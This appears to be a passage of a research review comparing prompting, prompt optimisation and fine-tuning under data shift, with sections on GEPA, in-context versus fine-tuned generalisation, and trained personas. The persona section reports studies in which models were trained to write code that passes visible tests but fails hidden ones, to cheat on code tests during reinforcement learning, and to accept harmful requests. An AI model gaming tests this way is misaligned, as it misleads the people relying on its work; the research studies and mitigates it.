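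GPO failed on questions with text-span answers because almost all the labels were wrong. The six labelling prompts were built from number questions, so they probably all asked for numbers. Only 3.7% of the labels that passed the agreement test were correct, compared with 94.2% on Flipkart and 84.3% on OpenbookQA. Agreement is good evidence that a label is correct when the prompts produce different mistakes, but here they produced the same one. The retailer would have this problem after cutting its returns window from 60 days to 30. With six prompts based on last year's answers, the model would approve a return on day 45 every time, and GPO would accept the wrong label because the answers agreed.

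It is also unclear how many operators need to avoid labelling. The prompts in the fourth row of the table were better than GPO's on all three targets, and each run used 72 correctly labelled target examples, 36 to write the candidates and 36 to choose among them. A retailer could perhaps label 72 messages in an afternoon.

### General wording against optimised wording

The human-written prompts plainly describe the task and the output format. The one for reviews is a request for a sentiment analysis and a one-word answer of positive, negative or neutral. It scored one point lower than the Yelp-optimised prompt on Yelp but 1.6 points higher on Flipkart. PromptPerfect, a commercial prompt-writing service, expanded it into a longer but equally general prompt, which scored 83.3 on Flipkart, higher than the single prompt that GPO produced using Flipkart reviews.

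On DROP, the plain prompt, which allows "a numerical value or a short string", scored 17 points more than the number-optimised prompt on text spans and three points more even on number questions. But on OpenbookQA the plain prompt scored 60.0, while the prompt optimised for SocialIQA scored 71.2. The plain prompt's wording may partly explain this gap if the scoring was strict, because it specifies a lower-case letter and the dataset's labels are capitals.

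General wording isn't reliably better on a new group. The comparison included only one human-written prompt per task, so it supports little beyond that conclusion. The clearest failures came from prompts that described the possible outputs too narrowly, which an operator can check for by reading the prompt.

### Tests with newer optimisers

Optimisers have improved a lot since APE. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of the system's attempts, along with written feedback, and proposes changes to the prompt. On all six tasks in the study, GEPA beat MIPROv2, a DSPy optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples together. The study's check on generalisation compares validation scores with test scores, so it doesn't show what happens when the data shift.

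*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tests GEPA on new topics. The agent runs on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA optimised the agent's two system prompts on 24 questions and used 24 more to choose among the candidates. The test set had 500 questions on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other 48 questions. A report scores 0 if its answer is wrong, and otherwise up to 1 depending on the quality of its citations.

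The average score on unseen topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and two repeats of the search gave somewhat larger gains. The optimised prompt scored higher on 287 questions and lower on 147. The gain on the validation questions had been 0.202, which overstated the improvement on unseen topics by a factor of about two and a half.

Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were training questions with their answers. Including the answers made little difference even on those exact questions, where the gain was 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics. The gain on new questions about the training topics was 0.112, so building the prompt for those topics brought little extra benefit. Lumer and colleagues also deleted the answers and tested the remaining rules on 100 unseen-topic questions. The rules kept about 57% of the gain, though the sample was too small to show whether the deletion mattered.

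The feedback given to the optimiser mattered more. On a smaller set of unseen topics, GEPA's prompts gained 0.075 when the feedback included separate comments on each aspect of citation quality, but lost 0.021 when it was only a single overall score. Each figure averages only two runs.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, used the prompt optimiser GEPA to optimise a prompt for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. With that prompt, the model scored 46.9% on the 2025 contest, compared with 47.0% without optimisation, and 54.2% on the 2026 contest, compared with 54.4%. A second optimiser made no progress even on the 2024 questions, so these results aren't evidence that the prompt went out of date. A prompt that helps with one mathematics problem often hurts on another, so different prompts have nearly equal average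 scores and an optimiser has little basis for choosing between them.

IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions about its output, and a good prompt helps with most of its questions. GEPA raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, although the test used kinds of instruction that did not appear in the training questions.

Gao and colleagues found a better mathematics prompt by optimising on only two carefully chosen questions from 2024. It scored 54.0% on the 2025 contest and 62.2% on the 2026 one. The prompt instructs the model to write out all its ideas, doubts and dead ends, while GEPA's prompt included advice on one type of geometry problem. Optimising on other small sets of questions gave much smaller gains, and some sets made the model worse.

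Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report results less favourable to optimisation in *TextReg*. They built prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven, and they also moved prompts between sets of school mathematics problems. One optimiser, TextGrad, rewrites a prompt using a language model's criticism. Across 24 combinations of six test sets and four small models, its prompts scored below a plain unoptimised prompt in 14 cases and above it in seven. On the harder puzzles, MIPROv2's average score was up to two points below the plain prompt's on one type of puzzle and two to four points above it on the other.

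Fu and colleagues changed the model as well as the task. They optimised the prompts using one model and tested them on four others, and a change of model can itself raise or lower accuracy. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such changes raised accuracy and 16 lowered it. When Fu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for both optimisation and testing, TextGrad's prompts scored 47.6% on one of the seven-object puzzles, compared with 38.0% for prompts optimised using the other model and 36.5% for the plain prompt. The change of model therefore probably explains much of Llama-3-8B's poor result.

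TextGrad's prompts also grew from 41 tokens to 351 over twelve rounds of rewriting. Over the same rounds, accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8% in a subset of the tests. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) likewise warns that prompts can fill up with case-specific rules when a model rewrites them for one task after another. Fu and colleagues' remedy discards corrections tied to a single example and pushes the optimiser towards shorter, broader rules. It raised accuracy on the seven-object puzzles to 47.0%, but scored about two points lower than TextGrad on the original three-object tasks.

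Optimised prompts also did badly in other tests on data they were not optimised for. Every method in *TRPrompt* (2025) lost accuracy on datasets it had not trained on. In *PromptOps* (2026), some optimised prompts for LLM judges did worse than the unoptimised prompt right after a shift. In *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025), prompts from two older optimisers scored below the default system prompt on reasoning tasks. This happened even when the prompts had been optimised on reasoning tasks, so the change of domain can't be the main cause. A system prompt optimised across many tasks at once did better.

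Lumer, Gao, Fu and their colleagues all compare optimised prompts with unoptimised ones. None of them optimised another prompt for the new data, so they don't measure the re-optimisation gap that Li and colleagues measured. They also don't divide their data by user. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves a prompt from collected conversations, and lists the effect of a changing user population as an open question.

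### Optimising for the worst case

An operator who expects the mix of requests to change can build that into the objective. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, who was not part of the 2023 team, looks for the prompt with the best worst-case score over a range of possible distributions:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,r(\mathrm{LLM}(p,x),\,y)\,]$$

Here *D* measures how far a distribution *Q* is from the original data *P*, and ε sets how large a shift the prompt should withstand. Suppose the retailer wants a prompt that can cope with any mix between 90/10 and 60/40. The old prompt's lowest score in that range is 81%, and the rewritten prompt's is 86%. This objective therefore selects the rewritten prompt, even though it scores 2.5 points lower than the old one while the mix stays at 90/10. With the usual choices of *D*, such as the Kullback–Leibler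 divergence, *Q* can only change how common the existing kinds of request are, so the objective does not account for new kinds, such as the retailer's first questions about electric bikes.

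## The same task learned from a prompt and by fine-tuning

LENS and the experiments by Li and colleagues used different tasks, models and data, so we can't tell from their results whether prompted or fine-tuned behaviour copes better with change. A fairer experiment gives one model the same information either in its prompt or through training, then tests both versions on different data. Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same population as the examples, and out-of-distribution if it comes from another. Several experiments since 2023 have used this design, but most use deliberately tricky or artificial test material instead of requests from new users.

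### The belief that prompting generalises better

Several studies in 2022 and 2023 concluded that in-context learning works better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, but their comparisons were unequal. For example, Si and colleagues compared a prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million. The fine-tuned models also trained on whole datasets, while GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt. The conclusion was still plausible, because a model trained on a narrow dataset can learn shortcuts that work only on that dataset, whereas prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

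In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. They used seven sizes of OPT, an early family of open models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model received 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as training data. The researchers repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

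The main task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with examples from RTE or MNLI. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, which targets the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words. A model using this shortcut would accept that "the lawyer paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the lawyer". Moving from RTE or MNLI to HANS is a covariate shift.

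| Model size (parameters) | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, examples from RTE | 2 | 3 | 12 | 11 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, examples from MNLI | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The leads are in percentage points. Fine-tuning was well ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two methods were about equal at 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at the largest size, probably because they used results where they had picked the best version of each model by its HANS score. For the table, they picked the fine-tuned version by its score on the original data, as an operator who hasn't yet seen the new data would have to.

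This choice matters because a model's out-of-distribution accuracy can change sharply during training while its ordinary accuracy hardly moves. When Mosbach and colleagues used HANS scores to choose which saved version to keep, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model did as well on HANS as on RTE in seven of ten runs. For the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on only 50 random out-of-distribution examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. An operator who keeps several saved versions of a fine-tuned model could perhaps label 50 recent messages and switch to the version that handles them best, without retraining.

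Fine-tuning also did better with Pythia, another family of models, by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and 6 points at 12 billion. A further task, recognising paraphrases, was too hard to be informative, since only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the OPT models could read only 2,048 tokens at once and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. A prompt couldn't fit 32 examples from RTE, while fine-tuning kept improving with up to 128. The study is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning is inherently brittle, but it doesn't show which method works better on a current model with a prompt of several thousand words.

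### Drawing conclusions from facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used a much more capable model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. They either put a whole set of documents in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 200 to 1,000 steps. They then tested it with questions whose answers follow from the documents but aren't stated there in the form asked. All the facts were invented, so the model couldn't have learned them earlier.

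The largest difference came from a set of 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, taken from an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues. For the celebrities in the test, the training sentences always gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description and four possible names. The model chose the right name almost every time when all the sentences were in its prompt. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names that had come after a description during training, whereas the correct names had only come before one. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

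Other tests showed smaller differences:

| Test | Material | Prompting compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a comparison between two invented things | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Somewhat better |
| Combining two statements into a conclusion | 69 examples | Much better |
| Reversals and conclusions within an invented classification of animals and objects | 2,200 documents about 110 categories | Moderately better |
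| Inferring a category's properties from its parent category alone | Same documents | Hardly any better |

In the invented classification, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can use the second fact, as well as the first, to conclude that eagles are birds.

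The advantage of prompting also depended on the model and the wording. A smaller version, Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including those that required combining statements. Prompting became less accurate when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. The prompts also didn't always contain all the documents used for fine-tuning. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of them because the model did worse with longer prompts, though many facts appeared in several documents.

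They then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve the fine-tuning data, with two kinds of generated text:

- The model rephrased and reversed each training sentence on its own.
- The model read the full set of documents, then wrote out everything that followed from one of them in combination with the others.

Adding this text to the training data raised the fine-tuned model's scores across the tests. On the celebrities the model did about as well as prompting, and on many of the other tests it did better. The extra computation happens once, before training, so the documents don't need to be in the prompt for every request.

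The retailer could use this method when fine-tuning its assistant on the returns policy. From the sentence "customers have 30 days to return an item", a model could generate "a return on day 45 is too late" and "an item bought on 1 March can go back until 31 March". If the policy changed, the retailer would have to find and replace every generated sentence that depended on the old policy and then train again, whereas with a prompt it would only have to edit one line.

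Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on learning a procedure, using made-up rules for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning with a few examples but hardly improved as they added more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of expressions as on the combinations in the examples.

Most of these tests changed the questions but not the facts, as when customers ask about an unchanged returns policy in ways its author didn't expect. For that situation, the results favour putting the policy in the prompt, at least with a capable model.

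### Learning an artificial grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught models artificial languages, because with natural language it is hard to measure how different two datasets are, and models may have seen the test questions before. Each artificial language is a set of strings of symbols, such as digits, that a grammar can produce. They tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 1,024 example strings. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes over the strings. For in-context learning, the prompt contained only the strings.

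They measured whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct string than to one with a single edit that broke the grammar. The score is the chance that a random correct string ranks above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. They chose this test because a prompted model and a fine-tuned one process different text with different weights, which makes their raw probabilities hard to compare.

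The fine-tuned models did better than the prompted ones on new strings from the language they had learned. All 18 passed 0.99 with enough examples, typically about 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for the model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning still did better in most models when both methods used the same number of examples. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in three models of about 7 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-2).

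Ghosh and colleagues then changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the altered languages without further examples. Prompting and fine-tuning scored about the same, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

Changing a grammar rule is a concept shift, since some strings that used to be correct no longer are. Every example the models had seen followed the old rule, so neither version could have learned the new one. The retailer would see the same result if it cut its returns window and told neither its prompted assistant nor its fine-tuned one. So the tie doesn't show that the two would cope equally well with new kinds of request under an unchanged policy. On sentence pairs from MNLI, where the rule stays the same, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had. Ghosh and colleagues attributed the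 different outcome to flaws in natural-language datasets, but the kind of shift could also explain it.

They recommend prompting for out-of-distribution tasks because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. The equal scores on the altered languages don't support this recommendation, though it may still be good advice.

Prompting results also varied much more than fine-tuning results with the symbols the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same. Prompting did worst on tokens that were rare in the models' pretraining data. A company whose requests contain many unusual product codes might have a similar problem, though the experiments didn't test this.

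### Why the two methods generalise differently

Fine-tuning on a set *D* of *n* training texts reduces the loss

$$\mathrm{loss}(D) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in D}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\log P(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ is the *i*-th token of text *s*. Each probability depends only on earlier tokens, so a sentence that gives a celebrity's name and then her description makes the description more likely after the name. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for producing the name after the description. The generated reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' remedy add sentences that do.

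When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both the name and the description when it answers. Its earlier training already taught it to reverse a relation or combine two statements, so it doesn't need to have stored the fact in a usable form. This explains why prompting did well on inferences, and why it was weaker in a smaller model, which has learned these skills less well.

An experiment with much smaller models suggests where this stops working. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch on numbers instead of text. They trained one copy only on linear functions of 20 variables, a second on quadratic functions, and a third on small neural networks. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of a new function, and the model learned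 to predict each output from the examples before it.

Each copy could learn new functions of the type it was trained on from the examples in its prompt. When the examples came from another type of function, it behaved as if it were fitting its own type to them. With enough examples, the copy trained on linear functions made about the same errors on quadratic ones as an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples. More examples couldn't fix this, because 2 and −2 have the same square and no straight line through zero can match both.

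The errors also peaked at exactly 20 examples, the number of coefficients in the linear function. A linear model with 20 coefficients can usually fit 20 examples perfectly, but its predictions for other inputs are often far off. The copies trained on linear and quadratic functions both had this peak when tested on other types of function, which suggests they were still doing some form of linear regression.

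Wang and colleagues found signs of the same limit in Llama-3-8B, a general language model. They sorted random words into ten categories by an arbitrary mathematical rule, which the model had to work out from examples in the prompt. The model scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt already included the same word with its label, so it only had to copy the label. A GPT-2 trained on the task learned to do it, so the task was possible.

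Wang and colleagues also tested an ability that other researchers had taken as evidence that models learn new tasks from a prompt. Language models can classify film reviews even when the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative". In experiments with small models, this worked only when the distinction behind the labels was familiar. The models could find similar examples and copy their labels, but they failed when the underlying rule was a new type.

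A commercial model is trained on far more kinds of task than a GPT-2 that learned one type of function, and applying a returns policy is well within what its training covers. The limit is more likely to matter for an in-house coding scheme whose categories follow no pattern an outsider would recognise. A few dozen examples in a prompt may not be enough to teach such a scheme, and fine-tuning may be the better choice.

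None of these experiments tested a typical system prompt. The Mosbach, Ghosh and Wang studies used examples to teach models, and the Lampinen study mostly used statements of fact. A system prompt also contains instructions, such as "never discuss a competitor's prices". A model can draw every correct conclusion from a document and still break such a rule, so rule-following needs to be tested separately.

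### Accuracy on later data

The most useful experiment for an operator would be to teach a model the same task from a prompt and by fine-tuning, using older data, and then score both versions on newer data from the same source. Most research on how language tools age covers only trained models. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) trained classifiers to detect abusive comments on a German newspaper's site. The classifiers became less accurate as their training data aged, and those trained before the COVID-19 pandemic did much worse on comments written during it.

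How much a model's performance drops over time depends on the task. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested models on five tasks using Twitter posts. Models did worse on later posts at recognising names and detecting hate speech, but not significantly worse at identifying a post's topic or sentiment. Names and insults change quickly, while the words people use to complain or praise probably change less.

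Prompted models don't escape this problem, because they also rely on weights trained on older text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models trained on text from a single year predicted text from distant years less well than text from nearby ones. Their predictions worsened more for later years than for earlier ones. There is also no reliable way to prepare the weights for future data. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested several methods of combining or extrapolating a model's past weights, on tasks including news summarization and tagging. None consistently beat using the latest weights.

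Searches found no comparison of prompted and fine-tuned versions of one model on later moderation decisions, clinical notes, news articles or support tickets. *Hatevolution* (2025) tests 20 large language models for bias towards particular periods in hate-speech detection, and notes that earlier studies of the problem used older kinds of model.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to predict events later in a hospital stay, such as whether a patient would need a ventilator. They trained it on 6,400 questions with known outcomes and tested it on 500 more. They measured how often the model rated a case where the event happened as riskier than one where it didn't. Fine-tuning raised this from 0.70 to 0.80. The 0.70 came from the same model prompted with instructions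 but none of the 6,400 examples, so the two versions didn't have the same information. A prompted GPT-5 also reached 0.80, so using a stronger model improved accuracy as much as fine-tuning did. The test patients weren't from a later period than the training patients, so the results don't show how well either version holds up over time.

### Company filings from 2015 to 2020

The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which updated both prompts and weights year by year on data from one source. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator and predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers worked through the filings from 2015 to 2020 in order, using about 500 from each year for the update. After each year's update, they tested the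 model on 50 filings from every year, past and future.

Two of the methods changed only the prompt. One was GEPA, the optimiser described earlier, and the other was ACE, which maintains a written playbook of advice. Other methods changed the weights:

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy on later years |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | Fell |
| ACE | Prompt | Fell, despite a better fit to past years |
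| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | Stayed near 50% |
| SDFT, which keeps the model close to its previous version | Weights | Rose to about 62% |
| SDPO, which learns from the model's own better and worse answers | Weights | Held up |
| GRPO, which rewards correct answers | Weights | Fell |

The prompts did badly on later filings, but so did one of the methods that changed the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning learned almost nothing. Changing the weights therefore did not reliably produce improvements that lasted. SDFT and SDPO both learn from the model's own outputs, which may have stopped them from fitting too closely to one year. GEPA's prompts, by contrast, accumulated generic advice about reading financial reports.

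Even this pattern is uncertain. Share prices are very hard to predict, and the model began at chance, about 50%. The 62% comes from the last test on a future year, which used only 50 filings because the study's data ended in 2020. The standard error for a sample that small is about seven points, and 62% means 31 correct predictions instead of the 25 expected by chance. SDFT's accuracy on past years stayed at about 50%, so it did better on a year it hadn't seen than on the years it had trained on. That could be luck, or the model may have predicted "up" more often in a year when more of the shares rose.

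The study doesn't report the re-optimisation gap for the filings either, though its design could provide it. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on year *j* after updating on every year up to *i*. The study's measure of how well learning carries forward is the average of

$$R_{k-1,k}-R_{0,k}$$

which compares the version updated up to the year before with the original, unadapted model. For an operator deciding whether to update a prompt, the more useful figure is $R_{k,k}-R_{k-1,k}$, the gain from including the new year. The filings results instead average accuracy over all past years and all future years, which hides this gain.

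The same researchers also tested how well each method learned facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Each of three rounds supplied 500 changed facts to learn, 50 more for testing, and 50 facts that hadn't changed. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, by writing new facts into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 over the three rounds. SDFT, the best method on the filings, did worse here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

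Much of that damage may not have been real, because many of the supposed changes to facts were only edits to formatting or wording. When the researchers removed these edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it hadn't learned the changed ones either. They name only GRPO and SDPO as clearly learning some of the changed facts. Both had final scores of about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the unadapted model at SDPO's last stage.

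A third test gave the model three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. GEPA improved accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after it optimised the prompt for biology. With SDFT, the model ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks. The loss matters less for a prompt than for weights, because an operator can save the finance prompt and reuse it for later finance questions. It matters more for an assistant like the retailer's, where one prompt has to handle every kind of message.

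The retailer could run the missing comparison on its own records. It would tune a prompt and fine-tune a model on the same messages from the first half of last year, then score both on messages from the second half. With 1,000 test messages instead of 50, the standard error of each score would be under two percentage points.

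## Personas and rules written in a prompt or trained into the weights

A behaviour specification also covers conduct, meaning the model's tone, its persona, and what it refuses or allows. The retailer's system prompt might tell the assistant to be warm and brief, to refuse to give legal advice, and never to discuss a competitor's prices. An assistant can break these rules while handling every refund correctly. Several studies since 2025 have tested conduct that comes from a prompt, training, or both. They varied the system prompt, the pressure from the user, or the kind of task. None compared different populations of users, so they are only indirect evidence about how conduct holds up when a product's customers change.

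### Users who ask the model to drop its persona

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave eleven personas to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic one, a poetic one and a deliberately harmful one. Each began as a "constitution" of about ten handwritten sentences in the first person, describing how the assistant behaves. Training then had two stages:

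1. A larger model answered a set of requests with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same requests without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made the small model favour the larger model's answers over its own.
2. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on those.

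The persona therefore started out as a prompt, and training copied its effects into another model's weights.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the personas held up when users told the models to stop acting. They added one of eight such instructions to 500 requests, for example to "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted the persona behind each reply. Models that had the persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their personas best on average. Activation steering, which shifts numerical values inside the model as it generates text, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

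The design of this test favours training, because the added instruction asks for the model's default manner and training had changed that default. A prompted model that drops its sarcasm is following the instruction, but the trained model has no other default to return to. That is an advantage if the persona needs to persist, but a fault if a bereaved customer asks a jokey assistant to be serious.

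An LLM judge also rated the trained models' replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma (with a standard error of six points for Gemma). The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, may have favoured the trained models because they had learned to imitate its answers. Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability except with the harmful persona, but Qwen's score fell by about seven points with each of two benign personas on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

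### Simulated speakers at public meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used larger models to imitate real people. They transcribed video meetings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, and fine-tuned three models to speak as individual participants. They compared these with untuned models given only a system prompt, which described the speaker's views and style, quoted some of their remarks, and listed the topics and the other participants.

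For each speaker, a classifier learned to tell that person's real remarks from everyone else's. The top rows of the table show how often it classified simulated remarks as the speaker's own.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as the speaker, prompt only | 26% | 38% | 33% |
| Passed as the speaker, fine-tuned | 51% | 58% | 56% |
| Held a vote when one was due, prompt only | 17% | 9% | 16% |
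| Held a vote when one was due, fine-tuned | 55% | 30% | 32% |
| Answered questions appropriately, prompt only | 52% | 83% | 47% |
| Answered questions appropriately, fine-tuned | 68% | 66% | 79% |

Merrill and Srivastava then cut parts of the system prompt. Without the persona description, or without any system prompt, the untuned models passed as the speaker much less often and tended to summarise the discussion instead. The fine-tuned models depended much less on the prompt and often did better with a short one.

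The untuned models were likely to lose their personas, since the researchers had deleted almost everything that described how a particular councillor talks. The comparison behind the doubled pass rates was also unequal, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the transcripts themselves, while the prompts contained only a summary and some samples. The practical lesson is the narrower one that trimming a system prompt to save money can damage a prompted persona immediately, whereas a trained persona has some protection.

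After fine-tuning, Llama's simulated speakers sounded more like the real ones but answered questions less appropriately. Adding a little missing information to the prompt increased voting more than fine-tuning had. When Merrill and Srivastava put times on the agenda and had the speakers state the simulated time, untuned Llama held a vote in 59% of cases and untuned Qwen in 50%.

Fine-tuning also had mixed effects on drift within a single conversation, which reminders can reduce. From the first tenth of a meeting to the last, a classifier's accuracy at naming the intended speaker fell by 18 points for untuned GPT-OSS and 5 for the fine-tuned version. For Llama, it fell by 4 points without fine-tuning and 9 with it.

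### Trained behaviour that depends on the training prompt

Some trained behaviours do not survive a change of prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The goblin behaviour comes from a real case at OpenAI, in which creature metaphors rewarded under a "nerdy" persona spread to other personas.

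Each model trained under one system prompt, and the researchers then tested it under the others. Write $B(s';s)$ for how strongly a model trained under prompt *s* shows the behaviour under prompt *s′*. The narrowness of what it learned is

$$\Delta(s)=B(s;s)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s'\in S}B(s';s)$$

where *S* is the set of other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 95% of replies under its training prompt and in 35% on average elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 points.

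Models trained to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under most other prompts. When training used some of the more unusual prompts, the behaviour stayed largely confined to the training prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues could partly predict this before training by measuring how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no added system prompt. Behaviour trained under prompts that moved the state further tended to be more confined to those prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

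The proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt. Training under an ordinary prompt changes this default, so the trained behaviour also appears under other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes a very different character mostly changes how the model behaves as that character.

To test this explanation, they first used ordinary web text to train a model to reply under a "playful" prompt as it would under no prompt, then taught it a behaviour under the playful prompt. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26 points to 6, as expected, but for goblins it fell only from 62 to 51. So closeness to the default affects how far a behaviour spreads but doesn't fully determine it.

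This limits the claim that fine-tuning makes a behaviour independent of the prompt. If the retailer fine-tunes its assistant's tone with a long, distinctive system prompt in place and rewrites that prompt a year later, some of the trained tone could disappear. The models in the study were small and some of the behaviours were artificial, so the size of the risk for a commercial assistant is unknown. The retailer can check by running the fine-tuned model under the new prompt before releasing it.

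The opposite problem is a trained habit that appears where nobody wants it. To prevent this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose a penalty during training that keeps the model's replies close to those of a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the penalty cut the rate of cheating on code tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

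Adding a rule to the system prompt is a weaker remedy. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26%, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt. When instructed to accept harmful requests, the original model accepted 76%, so its training also only partly overrode the prompt.

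*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude. Anthropic's published system prompts made misplaced trained behaviours much less frequent but did not eliminate them.

### What a persona does to the rest of the answer

A persona can also interfere with other rules in the same conversation. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which the user had given the model a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote two versions of each, one with the role and one without. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as a word count, required keywords or a ban on commas. A simulated user then extended each conversation to three to five turns.

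The role made all eight models worse at following the constraints. The drop ranged from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 for Llama-3.3-70B, and was 20 for GPT-5.4. LLM-judge scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points for the four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 for GPT-5.4, but barely rose for Claude and Llama, so the role mostly made those two models worse. Ji and colleagues also report more unsupported specifics, such as invented references, but scores for avoiding them fell by at most 2.5 points and rose slightly in two models.

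The roles came from the user's opening message instead of an operator's system prompt, and the study didn't test trained personas, which may or may not weaken instruction-following in the same way. Maiya and colleagues' tests of general ability can't settle this, because none of them measures instruction-following. Until somebody tests it, an operator who wants both a character and a strict output format should check how often the model follows the format with and without the character.

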